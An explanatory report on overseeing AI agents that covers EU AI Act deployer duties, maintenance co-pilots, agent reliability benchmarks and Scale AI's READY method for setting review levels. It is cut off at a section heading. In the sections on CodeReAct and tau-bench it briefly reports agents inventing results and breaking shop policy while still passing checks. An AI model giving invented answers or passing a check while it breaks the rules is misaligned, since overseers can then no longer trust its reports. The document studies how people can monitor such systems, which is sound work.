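A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies offer an organisation chart as proof, which shows who is in charge but not whether that person has the time or skill for the job.

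As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design high-risk systems for effective oversight (Article 14) | Providers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Assign capable people to oversee them (Article 26) | Deployers | The same two dates |
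| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Already applies |

The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in listed fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but the July law softened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

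Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a company that keeps changing its agent may lose this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Most agents that businesses run are probably not high-risk. A tool that suggests how to handle an exchange is unlikely to qualify, while one that ranks job applicants very likely does. IAPP stresses that the classification depends on the system's purpose and how the company actually uses it, so calling it "just a chatbot" isn't enough. Writing down the decision and the reasons for it takes little effort and makes it much easier to defend.

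Maintenance is a less clear case. The listed fields include some critical infrastructure, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes, and AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product. The July law narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems meant only to assist users or optimise performance, but a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property. A co-pilot that suggests when to replace a filter is therefore probably excluded, but software that decides whether a gas compressor can safely keep running could be covered. For AI in machinery, the law moves most of the requirements into the EU's separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements there that apply by August 2, 2028.

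## Building a co-pilot for maintenance engineers

A maintenance co-pilot advises an engineer who can check the advice on the machine itself, for example by measuring a vibration. Such a test may take an hour, while a clerk can check a refund in seconds. The co-pilot saves time mainly on searching and writing, and it can help the engineer choose what to inspect first.

### From alert to closed work order

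Suppose a hospital has two chilled-water pumps, and one night the vibration reading on pump 2 rises above its limit. The job then goes roughly like this:

| Stage | What the co-pilot does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Retrieves recent readings and earlier alerts from the same sensor | Decides how soon to look at it |
| Background | Retrieves work orders, the manual and planned stops | Adds what the records lack, such as a noise an operator heard |
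| Diagnosis | Lists possible causes with the evidence for and against each | Chooses which cause to test first |
| Inspection | Suggests measurements | Checks the sensor, the bearing and the shaft |
| Decision | Recommends a repair and a date | Repairs the pump, keeps watching it or stops it |
| Planning | Drafts a work order with parts and steps | Corrects and approves it |
| Repair | Finds a procedure or part number on request | Isolates, repairs and tests the pump |
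| Closing | Drafts a note from the engineer's remarks | Confirms the cause and closes the order |

For pump 2, the co-pilot finds that a technician replaced a bearing four months ago and that an alert in March came from a loose sensor. It suggests that the vibration reading could come from a loose sensor, a misaligned shaft or a failing bearing. The engineer finds the sensor firmly attached, confirms the vibration with a handheld meter, and discovers that the shaft is misaligned. If she had just replaced the bearing again, the new one would probably have worn out early too.

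Most alerts don't lead to a repair. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring systems for rotating machinery catch most faults, but that less than 20% of their alarms are informative. Faulty cables and sensors cause many of the false alarms.

Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are real, and a co-pilot dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones. The engineer is left with 35 alarms, of which 19 are real. That is a big improvement, but one real fault has disappeared, so it is safer to move doubtful alarms down the list than to delete them.

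Löwenmark and colleagues also rank analysts' questions by how hard they are to automate. The easiest, such as which faults were most common this month, need only a search of old records. Judging how severe a fault has become is much harder, and analysts said help would matter most here. The hardest task is predicting how long a part will last and recommending what to do about it.

Löwenmark and colleagues built a co-pilot that makes recommendations by comparing a fault with similar past cases. It has no reliable model of how the fault will grow, so they treat its suggested repair dates as signs of urgency, not forecasts. Their evaluation is preliminary and relied on one experienced analyst.

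### Failure modes and mismatched names

Engineers use a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to record the known ways a machine can fail. For a pump, one row might link a worn bearing to rising vibration and temperature, and another might link a blocked inlet filter to falling flow. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) explains that an engineer can start from a failure and look up which sensor would show it, or start from an odd reading and look up which failures could cause it. Several failures can produce the same reading, so the engineer usually gets a list of possible causes.

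A model trained on these links may not apply them reliably. Damarla and Zhu trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of machine. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 88%, but it fell to between 41% and 43% when the researchers changed the questions, for example by rewording them and shuffling the options. A company should therefore test a co-pilot with questions in its technicians' own words, including their abbreviations.

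Matching records to machines can be a bigger obstacle. The same pump might be "P-102, chilled water pump 2" in the maintenance database and "CHWP_B" in the building's control system. If a contractor swapped two cables years ago, the signal labelled "CHWP_B" may come from pump 1. O'Donncha and colleagues describe inconsistent names and partial or ambiguous links between sensors and machines as normal in the companies they worked with.

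A language model can suggest which names belong together, but it shouldn't make the final match, because a wrong match affects every later diagnosis. Someone on site can often check a match at the next planned stop. When the operator switches off pump 2, the vibration signal labelled pump 2 should drop to almost nothing. If the signal labelled pump 1 drops instead, the labels are wrong. Until somebody has confirmed a match, the co-pilot should mark the signal as unconfirmed or leave it out.

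### How IBM's Condition Insight Agent works

O'Donncha and colleagues' system for IBM, the Condition Insight Agent, gives the model as little raw data as possible. It works in four steps.

First, ordinary code builds the evidence packet. It counts and groups past work orders, and it summarises each meter according to what the meter measures. For a temperature or pressure gauge, the code calculates how far each reading v is from the average:

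z = (v − average) ÷ standard deviation

It flags sudden jumps and readings with a large z, but ignores small fluctuations. For a meter that only counts upwards, such as a running-hours meter, it checks the increase since the last reading. Suppose the pump's meter normally gains 24 hours a day. A fall of 8,000 hours probably means someone replaced the meter. No gain for five days means either the pump or the meter has stopped, and an engineer may have to find out which.

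Alarms based on standard deviations can fail on gauges with few readings. In a set of ten readings, no reading can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. An alarm set at 3, a common threshold, would therefore never go off, however hot the pump got. A fixed temperature limit or a comparison with an earlier healthy period avoids this problem.

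Second, the system links the work orders to known failures. It turns each work-order description and each failure mechanism into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the set of matches T that makes this total as small as possible:

C·T − εH(T) + ρ₁KL(T1, w) + ρ₂KL(Tᵀ1, m)

C·T adds up the distances between matched items, so matching items with close meanings adds little to the total. The entropy term, H(T), spreads the matches out a little. The last two terms penalise leaving work orders (w) or failure mechanisms (m) unmatched, but don't forbid it. A note about repainting the pump can therefore stay mostly unmatched and need not count as evidence of a failure.

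Third, the model reads the packet and writes an overall verdict, an explanation, the main findings, recommendations and a confidence level. Its instructions tell it to use only the packet and include the rules for choosing between "Normal", "Needs Attention" and "Not Enough Data".

Fourth, separate code applies the same rules and compares its verdict with the model's. If an emergency work order is open, the rules give "Needs Attention", and the model answers "Normal", the code reports a discrepancy. IBM's developers use these discrepancies to find reasoning errors and improve the instructions.

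### What the rule check measures

O'Donncha and colleagues compared the full design with simpler versions. In the version of their paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026, the main results are:

| Model's input and instructions | Statements without support | Specific statements | Agreement with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records, simple request | 21.4% | 20% | 68% |
| Evidence packet, simple request | 0.3% | 66% | 70% |
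| Evidence packet, detailed rules | 0.8% | 71% | 91% |

With only work orders and basic facts about the machine, the detailed rules raised agreement from 68% to 89%. (A table in O'Donncha and colleagues' earlier preprint also gave 89% for the full packet, but its text said 91%, which the ACL version confirms.)

The evidence packet seems to contribute most to preventing unsupported statements, although the comparison may exaggerate its effect. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each statement was supported, which the paper defines as matching evidence in the structured packet. A model that read the raw records could therefore lose points for a true statement about something the packet left out. Even so, the share of specific statements more than tripled, which is hard to explain by scoring alone.

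The 91% measures how often the model agrees with IBM's rules, not how often it is right about the machine. At that rate, it would disagree with the rules on about 135 of 1,500 machines. Since the rules produce a verdict anyway, a company could display that verdict and use the model only to explain it. O'Donncha and colleagues don't report the more important figure, which is how often an engineer opened the machine and found what the summary described.

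They also ran the system on about 1,500 machines of 16 types at 14 sites. It labelled a substantial share of them "Not Enough Data", which is more useful than a confident guess. Engineers overruled it mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes that weren't in the records. For example, an engineer might ignore a warning about a pump that the site will scrap next month.

### How many hours it could save

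Practitioners told O'Donncha and colleagues that reviewing one machine by hand takes roughly 20 to 30 minutes, mostly spent collecting data from several systems. The co-pilot produces a summary in 15 to 30 seconds, but someone still has to check it. For all 1,500 machines, with illustrative times for the checks, the totals are:

| Method | Time per machine | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 20 to 30 minutes | 500 to 750 hours |
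| Co-pilot alone | 15 to 30 seconds | 6 to 13 hours of machine time |
| Engineer checks every summary | 5 to 10 minutes | 125 to 250 hours |
| Engineer checks 300 flagged machines and fully reviews 60 others | 10 minutes if flagged, 25 for the others | 75 hours |

If checking a summary takes 5 to 10 minutes, an engineer who checks every one needs between a sixth and a half of the time a manual review takes. Checks may take longer, because looking for missing evidence means going back to the original systems. Checking mainly the flagged machines is much quicker, but it depends on the co-pilot not labelling a failing machine as normal. The 60 full reviews would reveal this error if it were common, but probably not if it were rare.

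These savings are also partly hypothetical, because O'Donncha and colleagues say that companies currently review only a small fraction of their machines. A company that reviews 150 of its 1,500 machines by hand spends about 63 hours doing so. If it starts spending five minutes on a summary of every machine, the work doubles to 125 hours. The better coverage could still be worthwhile if it prevents breakdowns.

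### A co-pilot that writes its own analysis

The Condition Insight Agent answers one question, about a machine's condition. Engineers also ask questions that nobody planned for, such as which repairs they could combine during the next stop. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes CodeReAct, another IBM system, which answers such questions by writing short programs.

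Developers give CodeReAct a catalogue of approved functions for tasks such as retrieving work orders, counting failures and linking alerts to repairs. The model plans its next step, writes Python code that calls these functions, reads the result and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Each request must name the machine, the task and the period. If an engineer asks how repairs to chiller 9 varied during 2017, the code can retrieve the work orders, remove the planned maintenance and count the rest by month. In that year's records, repairs clustered in summer, while planned maintenance was spread fairly evenly.

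Staff had written the work orders as free text full of jargon, so the orders first needed labels. A language model drew up failure and maintenance codes from ISO 14224, an international standard for maintenance data, and added more when existing codes fitted a work order poorly, bringing the total to 137. Wrong labels would distort any count based on them, so engineers should check a sample before trusting the trends.

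Zhou and Patel tested CodeReAct on 36 requests, using data from 11 chillers. With only one attempt per request, it completed 72% with Granite, a small IBM model, and 56% with Mistral Large. Many failures were obvious, such as code that crashed. A more worrying failure came from a badly written filter that missed the relevant alerts, a result an engineer could easily read as good news.

Letting the system review its failure and try again helped. In a separate comparison, Granite completed 24 requests with one round and 29 with up to five. Without the step in which the model plans in words, it completed 12 and 20, respectively.

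The approved functions also mattered. Zhou and Patel removed all but two of them and gave Mistral Large five tasks. It could still filter and summarise records, but it invented results when it had to group related work orders. More detailed instructions fixed this. But when the model was asked to predict future work orders, the most detailed instructions made it invent an answer instead of simply failing, which is worse because the engineer may believe the answer. If a calculation matters, a programmer should write and test a function for it beforehand.

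The two systems suit different work. A routine review of 1,500 machines should use the same calculation each time, as the Condition Insight Agent does, while an engineer with an unusual question may accept some failed attempts from generated code. That code should run in a sandbox with read-only access. The answer should show the machine, the dates and the number of records it used, so the engineer can tell "no alerts in 4,200 records" from "no alerts in 0 records".

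### Choosing the right repair

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after an alert, when someone has to decide what to inspect or repair. It turns 118 expert-written rules for 16 types of equipment into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. A question describes the machine and the readings that triggered the rule, then usually asks which action fits best.

The best of the 29 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.6% when every type of equipment counted equally, and two other models were within a point of it. Nine practitioners averaged 45% on a small set of the questions. A practitioner at work can inspect the machine and look things up, so these scores don't mean that the models would do the job better.

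The models were much weaker when the researchers changed the questions:

- With ten possible answers instead of four, the best model's score fell to 59.8%. On pumps and cooling towers it fell below 35%.
- The researchers swapped "greater than" and "less than" in the conditions and added "none of the above" as an option. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time.
- Each extra arithmetic or comparison operation cut the odds of a right answer by 47%. If a model would otherwise be right 75% of the time, one more operation would bring that down to about 61%.

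The results with swapped conditions suggest that models often recognise the general form of a rule without checking the numbers. Some of the old answers may be more reasonable than they seem, because a stuck valve can make a room too cold as well as too hot. But the researchers checked the swapped questions by hand, and none of the eight models they tested chose "none of the above" more than 24% of the time.

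The simplest remedy is to have code compare the readings with their limits and give the model the result, such as "outlet temperature is 4 degrees above its limit". Large differences between types of equipment are also a reason to test each type separately.

Many of the 6,690 questions come from the same rule, so they provide less evidence than 6,690 independent questions would. De Silva and colleagues calculate that the main group of questions is equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, too few to distinguish the top models from one another. The leading models also date from early 2026, so a company should run its own test on current models.

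### When the plant already has a good diagnostic tool

Many plants already have software that classifies faults from sensor data. Putting a language model on top of it can make the final answer worse, as Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, found with seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, first alone and then with the answer from a conventional diagnostic tool:

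| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the tool's answer | 77.4% |
| Tool alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between the model's and the tool's answers | 92.8% |

The models mostly failed by ignoring correct advice from the tool. In 295 cases the model was initially wrong and the tool was right, and the model did not adopt the correction in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the model was initially right and the tool was wrong, the model accepted the error 15 times.

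The instructions may have contributed to this, because they said the tool's answer was not itself physical evidence. But the combination still did worse than the tool alone when Kim explicitly told the models to weigh the two sources. The loss is plausibly between about 1 and 12 percentage points.

It therefore makes sense to show the engineer the tool's diagnosis unchanged, with the model's explanation beside it. The screen should flag any disagreement between them, because the 92.8% shows how much a good choice between them could gain. The engineer may be able to make that choice by inspecting the machine. A company should also compare any new co-pilot with its existing tool, since Kim's combined system would have looked like a success if compared only with the language model.

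### Measured savings and claimed savings

There seems to be no published controlled trial of a language-model co-pilot with working maintenance technicians. The closest is *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu, 2024), a laboratory study in which 45 participants in three groups looked for faults in a model of a machine tool's sensor circuit. One group followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of checks, and finished 15% faster than a group with an "AI" aid that showed how likely each part was to have failed.

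This result is weak evidence about real co-pilots. The participants were students with no relevant experience, and the AI was simulated. Its probabilities were random, but arranged so that participants could finish in eight attempts, the same number as with the fault tree. A real system should save time by finding the fault in fewer attempts, so the experiment removed its main advantage. Shin and colleagues think the difference probably came from the screen design, which suggests that a long list of percentages can slow people down.

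Evidence from workplaces is mostly self-reported. CodeReAct now runs in a large data centre and in Maximo, IBM's maintenance software. In *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026), site engineers reported 25% to 40% faster diagnosis and fewer unplanned stops. They may be right, but people can overestimate such savings, as the Stanford doctors did. Timing the same kinds of job with and without the co-pilot would be much more convincing.

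Vendors' claims need even more caution. IBM's *AI speeds industrial maintenance troubleshooting* presents a co-pilot that the French company Crazylog built with IBM's AI software. It claims that searches take a third of the time and downtime falls by about 25%, worth around €240,000 a year per plant. The page gives no method or comparison group, and only three customers had adopted the product. The figures imply that downtime was costing each plant nearly €1 million a year, so at the same rate a plant that loses €200,000 a year would save €50,000.

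### Why equipment commands stay in ordinary controls

A safety function puts a machine into a safe state when something dangerous happens. For example, a pressure switch may stop a compressor before a pipe bursts. A safety function has to work every time, within a fixed period, even if the network is down. Engineers can test the switch across its whole range of pressures, but they can't do the same for a language model, whose answer may take several seconds and depend on the wording of the request. A co-pilot can read the state of a safety function, but it should have no way to change the function's limits or switch it off.

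Commands such as starting a pump or changing its speed are often less dangerous, but a wrong one can still damage equipment or injure somebody nearby. Russ Ford, an executive at the automation company Honeywell, wants limits on agents even though his company sells such systems. He says that agents may use generative AI to analyse a situation, but that fixed rules must constrain any action they take. In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), he recommends testing agents on simulators first and keeping people involved in emergencies, safety-critical decisions and unfamiliar situations.

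There is some evidence that language models are better at supervising a control system than at operating equipment directly. Damarla and Zhu cite an experiment in which a model was much better at tuning a water tank's controller than at controlling the tank itself.

Suppose the hospital wants an agent to adjust its chilled-water temperature to save electricity. This is closed-loop action, in which the agent makes a change, measures the effect and adjusts again without asking anyone. The ordinary controller could be set to accept only values from 6°C to 8°C, change the temperature by at most half a degree an hour, and return to 7°C if the agent stops responding. A separate safety function would prevent freezing whatever the agent did.

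Before switching this on, the hospital should run the agent as an adviser for a season and compare its suggestions with what the operators did. It should also test in a simulator what happens when a sensor fails. Even 300 suggestions in a row without a harmful one would not rule out a true rate of 1% harmful suggestions. The agent should also beat a conventional control program, which may save as much electricity and is easier to test.

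In maintenance, the first actions worth automating are probably administrative. For example, an agent that opens an inspection request when a sensor goes silent risks only a wasted visit. The evidence for more ambitious plans is thin. Siemens' *How AI Agents Transform Industrial Operations* describes a production line where one agent spots a problem, another finds the cause and a third adjusts the machines, with people keeping the final approval. But the post presents this mainly as a future development and names no plant that works this way.

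### Wrong machines, old manuals and untested causes

The most dangerous mistake a co-pilot can make is to identify the wrong machine. If it confuses pumps 1 and 2, the engineer may shut down the healthy pump and leave the hospital's cooling dependent on the failing one. Worse, a technician could start work on a pump that is still running. The work order should show the pump's tag number and location, and the technician should scan the tag on the machine. The technician should still do the usual check that the power is off.

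A co-pilot can quote a manual accurately and still give a wrong answer if the manual is outdated. Suppose a pump manufacturer changed the bearing in 2022 and lowered the recommended amount of grease, but the co-pilot finds the 2018 manual, quotes it correctly and links to the right page. A reviewer who follows the link will see that the quotation matches and may miss the error. To prevent this, the company has to store each manual with the models, serial numbers and dates it covers, and remove old versions from the search. If the pump's serial number is missing, the co-pilot should ask for it.

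A plausible cause can enter the maintenance history as fact without anyone testing it. The co-pilot suggests bearing wear, the technician replaces the bearing, the vibration drops, and the technician writes "bearing wear" in the closing note. But the technician also realigned the shaft while refitting the pump, and that may have solved the problem. The next time, the co-pilot retrieves the note and suggests bearing wear with more confidence. After a few such repairs, part of the maintenance history consists of the co-pilot's own guesses.

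To break this cycle, the closing form should record the suggested and confirmed causes separately and ask how the technician confirmed the cause. "Measured 0.4 mm misalignment" is stronger evidence than "vibration stopped after repair". The form also needs a "cause unknown" option. The co-pilot should give little weight to unconfirmed causes.

Engineers may also lose skill if they stop diagnosing faults themselves. This would matter most for unusual faults, where there are few records and the co-pilot is least reliable. There is little direct evidence of this skill loss in maintenance so far. A co-pilot could also help beginners learn by showing them similar past cases. On some jobs, engineers could record their own diagnosis before seeing the co-pilot's, which would keep them in practice as well as help to detect automation bias.

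### Co-pilots for online services

Site reliability engineers do a similar job for software. When an online service slows down or fails, they look through logs and recent changes to find the cause, then fix it. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use agents to advise these engineers.

In case C10, the agent recommends an action and an engineer carries it out. In C16, the agent investigates incidents in read-only mode, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer reviews. The C16 team built its own layer of simple functions around the production tools, so the agent can call the functions but can't see the details of the systems behind them. C16 sends simple subtasks to smaller models and complex reasoning to stronger ones, which saves money.

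Suppose an online shop's payment page starts failing at 14:05. The agent finds that the errors come from code a developer changed in a 14:02 release, and suggests going back to the previous version. Before doing so, the engineer checks that the release didn't also alter the database, since the old version might then fail too.

This work is easier to automate than pump repairs. Software logs often record events to the second, and an engineer can try a fix on one server before applying it to the rest. If the errors stop within a minute, the diagnosis was probably right. A company could therefore let an agent reverse a recent release on its own sooner than it would let one control a pump, provided the release changed no data. But Pan and colleagues found that even C16, whose purpose is to diagnose and resolve incidents, left the final action to engineers.

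## Testing the system and changing its limits after release

Suppose a co-pilot diagnoses 80% of faults correctly. If engineers correct three-quarters of its mistakes, 95% of the final diagnoses are right, but if they correct only one mistake in 20, 81% are. Testing the co-pilot alone gives 80% in both cases, so a company has to test the co-pilot and the engineers together.

A more accurate agent can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose an old agent is right 80% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of its errors because they are obvious. The system is then right 98% of the time. If a new agent is right 90% of the time but its errors are subtle and reviewers catch only half of them, the system is right 95% of the time.

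### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most tests report average success, which hides whether an agent would handle the same case correctly again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but an agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt.

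If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With four successes in five attempts, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. The average success rate is 80% and pass@3 is 100%.

Yao and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service, with a second model playing the customer. On retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been nearly perfect on some tasks and poor on others.

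GPT-4o is old, but newer models are inconsistent too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. A test should therefore include the same case in several wordings. (The study covers only two benchmarks.)

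A company can estimate how many refunds will go wrong from the agent's average accuracy alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time makes about 100 errors in 1,000 cases, whether it always fails on the same kind of case or fails at random. Repeated runs show whether the company can predict where the errors will be. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. It makes sense to send the "never" group straight to a person, because retries rarely help. On one type of case in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents got no task fully right on all three attempts, and the same failures recurred.

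### Deciding what counts as success

In *τ-bench*, an agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state and tells the customer the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. A business should usually count a task as successful only if the result is right, the evidence supports it, and the agent followed the required steps.

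This stricter definition can change the results a lot. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent had to decide from a patient's record whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict, cited its evidence and stated its confidence. About 22% of all runs had a disqualifying fault in the process. Counting these runs as failures reduced the systems' success rates by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points.

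The answer key also needs checking. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. When an agent disagrees with a past decision, an expert should review the case before anyone counts the disagreement as the agent's mistake.

### How READY sets the amount of review

Chatrath and colleagues work at Scale AI, which published their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), in September 2026. READY looks for the cheapest oversight policy, the rule for which cases a person reviews, that makes the agent and its reviewers reliable enough. It works like this:

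1. The company runs the agent on a representative set of cases and records whether each result is right and how confident the agent was.
2. Using half of the cases, it finds the cheapest policy that meets the target.
3. It freezes that policy.
4. It tests the policy on the other half. The policy passes only if the lower end of the estimate's margin of error is above the target.

In the clinical audits, a person reviews every case where the agent's confidence is below a threshold t. Let c(t) be the share of cases that go through without review, a(t) the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Then:

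reliability = c(t) × a(t) + (1 − c(t)) × h

cost per case = agent's cost + cost of one review × (1 − c(t))

READY picks the lowest-cost threshold t that meets the reliability target. If every review costs the same, this is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, regardless of case difficulty or queue length. Nobody reviewed the clinical audits, and they recommend measuring the actual rate in future.

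In the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The difference came from their confidence scores. When a right verdict was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher score about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% for guessing.

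The size of this gap depends heavily on the assumption about reviewers:

| Reviewed cases assumed to end up right | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems are nearly equal again, so a company that hasn't measured how accurate its reviewers are can't tell how much the better confidence score helps.

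The 76% target is very low. It allows almost a quarter of audits to be wrong, and three of the 16 systems were right 75.7% of the time without review. A higher target would have made the agents look much less useful. At 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of cases, partly because the reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time.

The review shares are also larger than the minimum needed to reach 76%. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half of the cases, which left a margin in case results on the second half were worse by chance. Sonnet 5 with its reviewers then reached an estimated 85.6% on the second half. A looser threshold that sent only 12% of cases to review would also have met the target, but choosing it after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of testing on unseen cases. Across all systems and targets, 95%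 of policies met their target with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

When process faults count as failures, Sonnet 5 needs 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needs 46.9%, so the gap roughly halves. (The text of *READY or Not* describes both as undeployable under this definition, but its own table shows both qualifying.)

These results all come from one workflow, and Scale AI sells data and evaluation services, so it benefits if companies decide they need this kind of testing. However, the researchers did report a result that contradicted their prediction that sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a person would waste reviewers' time. A policy that did this needed slightly less review on average than one that used confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%). A company should try simple rules like this before relying on a confidence score.

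### How much review a confidence score can save

Suppose an agent is right on 730 of 1,000 cases. The company sends the 200 cases in which the agent was least confident to reviewers, who correct every error in them. The agent is right on 704 of the other 800, so the system gets 704 + 200 = 904 cases right, or 90.4%.

The agent made 270 errors, and 174 of them (64%) are among the 200 cases in which it was least confident. If the company picked cases for review at random, it would have to review about 64% of all cases, or about 644, to include as many errors.

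Real reviewers miss errors, which changes the result:

| Reviewers | Right after reviewing the 200 least confident | Random review needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every error | 90.4% | 64% |
| Correct 80% of errors and spoil nothing | 86.9% | 64% |
| Get 90% of all reviewed cases right, as READY assumes | 88.4% | 91% |
| Correct 14% of errors and spoil nothing | 75.4% | 64% |

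Missed errors reduce the benefit of both methods equally, so the random share stays at 64%. The share rises in the third row because reviewers there also change one in ten of the agent's right answers to wrong ones, and a random selection contains far more right answers. The last row uses roughly the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. At that rate, 200 reviews fix only about 24 cases.

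Weaker reviewers also can't easily make up the difference by reviewing more cases. If they correct 80% of errors, getting back to 90.4% could take around 560 reviews instead of 200, unless the confidence score also helps find errors among the other 800 cases.

The confidence score in this example is better than the real ones. In the clinical audits, Sonnet 5 was right on 83.7% of the half of cases where it was most confident, which implies about 61% for the other half. If perfect reviewers checked that other half, the system would be right about 92% of the time. Random review would need to cover about 70% of cases to match that, so the score would cut review from about 70% of cases to 50%. That is useful, but a much smaller reduction than the one in the example, from 64% to 20%.

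### Releasing the system in stages

Consider an agent that will handle refunds of up to $50 at a company with 1,000 such refunds a day. A cautious release has four stages:

| Stage | Who decides the refunds | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Staff already have | Accuracy, consistency and rare cases | Differences between old records and live data |
| Parallel running | Staff, who don't see the agent's answers | Live data, delays and missing documents | How reviewers and customers react |
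| Small live share | Agent and reviewers, for 5% of customers | The whole system under real conditions | Rare errors |
| Wider use | Agent and reviewers, for 20%, then 50%, then all | A full workload and unusual customers | Slow changes over time |

The company can test the agent on past cases with little effort and run each case several times. However, the results can overstate the agent's ability if the records include information added after the clerk's decision. For example, if a clerk later added "refunded, parcel lost" to the record, the agent can read the answer there. The company should restore each record to how it looked when the clerk had to decide.

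Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed had no formal set of test cases and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. Teams in several fields had started with a small set of questions with known answers, then added expert-checked cases from real users. This is a sensible way to start, as long as the company sets aside some cases that nobody uses to improve the agent.

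In parallel running, the agent receives each new case at the same time as the staff and records what it would do, but it has no tool for issuing refunds. This catches problems such as a tracking record that arrives two hours after the complaint. It is less informative for long conversations, because the customer answers the clerk's questions, not the agent's.

The small share of live cases is the first real test of the reviewers because they now have a queue and a deadline. The company should choose customers at random and compare their results with everyone else's. Starting with employees' own requests also makes sense if there are enough of them. Staff need a switch that returns all cases to them immediately.

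The company should decide before each stage what result would justify the next one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot. The number of cases matters as much as the percentage. Three errors in 100 refunds and 12 in 400 are both 3%, but with 100 refunds the true error rate could still be almost 8%, while with 400 a rate above 5% is unlikely. At 50 live refunds a day, collecting 400 cases takes eight days, but some errors take longer to appear, so a live trial has to last long enough for complaints and disputes to arrive.

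### What to log

To find out why a case went wrong, staff need to be able to reconstruct it. For each case, the system should save:

- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and oversight policy
- the records the agent read, and each tool call with its result
- the agent's confidence, and whether the case went to a person
- what the reviewer saw, decided and changed, and how long it took
- what happened later, such as a complaint, a reversed payment or a repeat contact

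The last item is easy to forget because it is often stored in another system, but without it the log shows only whether the reviewer agreed with the agent. These logs contain a lot of customer data, so the company should restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

Someone also has to check a random sample of the cases that nobody reviewed, as experts do in the insurance-approval system.

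### When to narrow the limits

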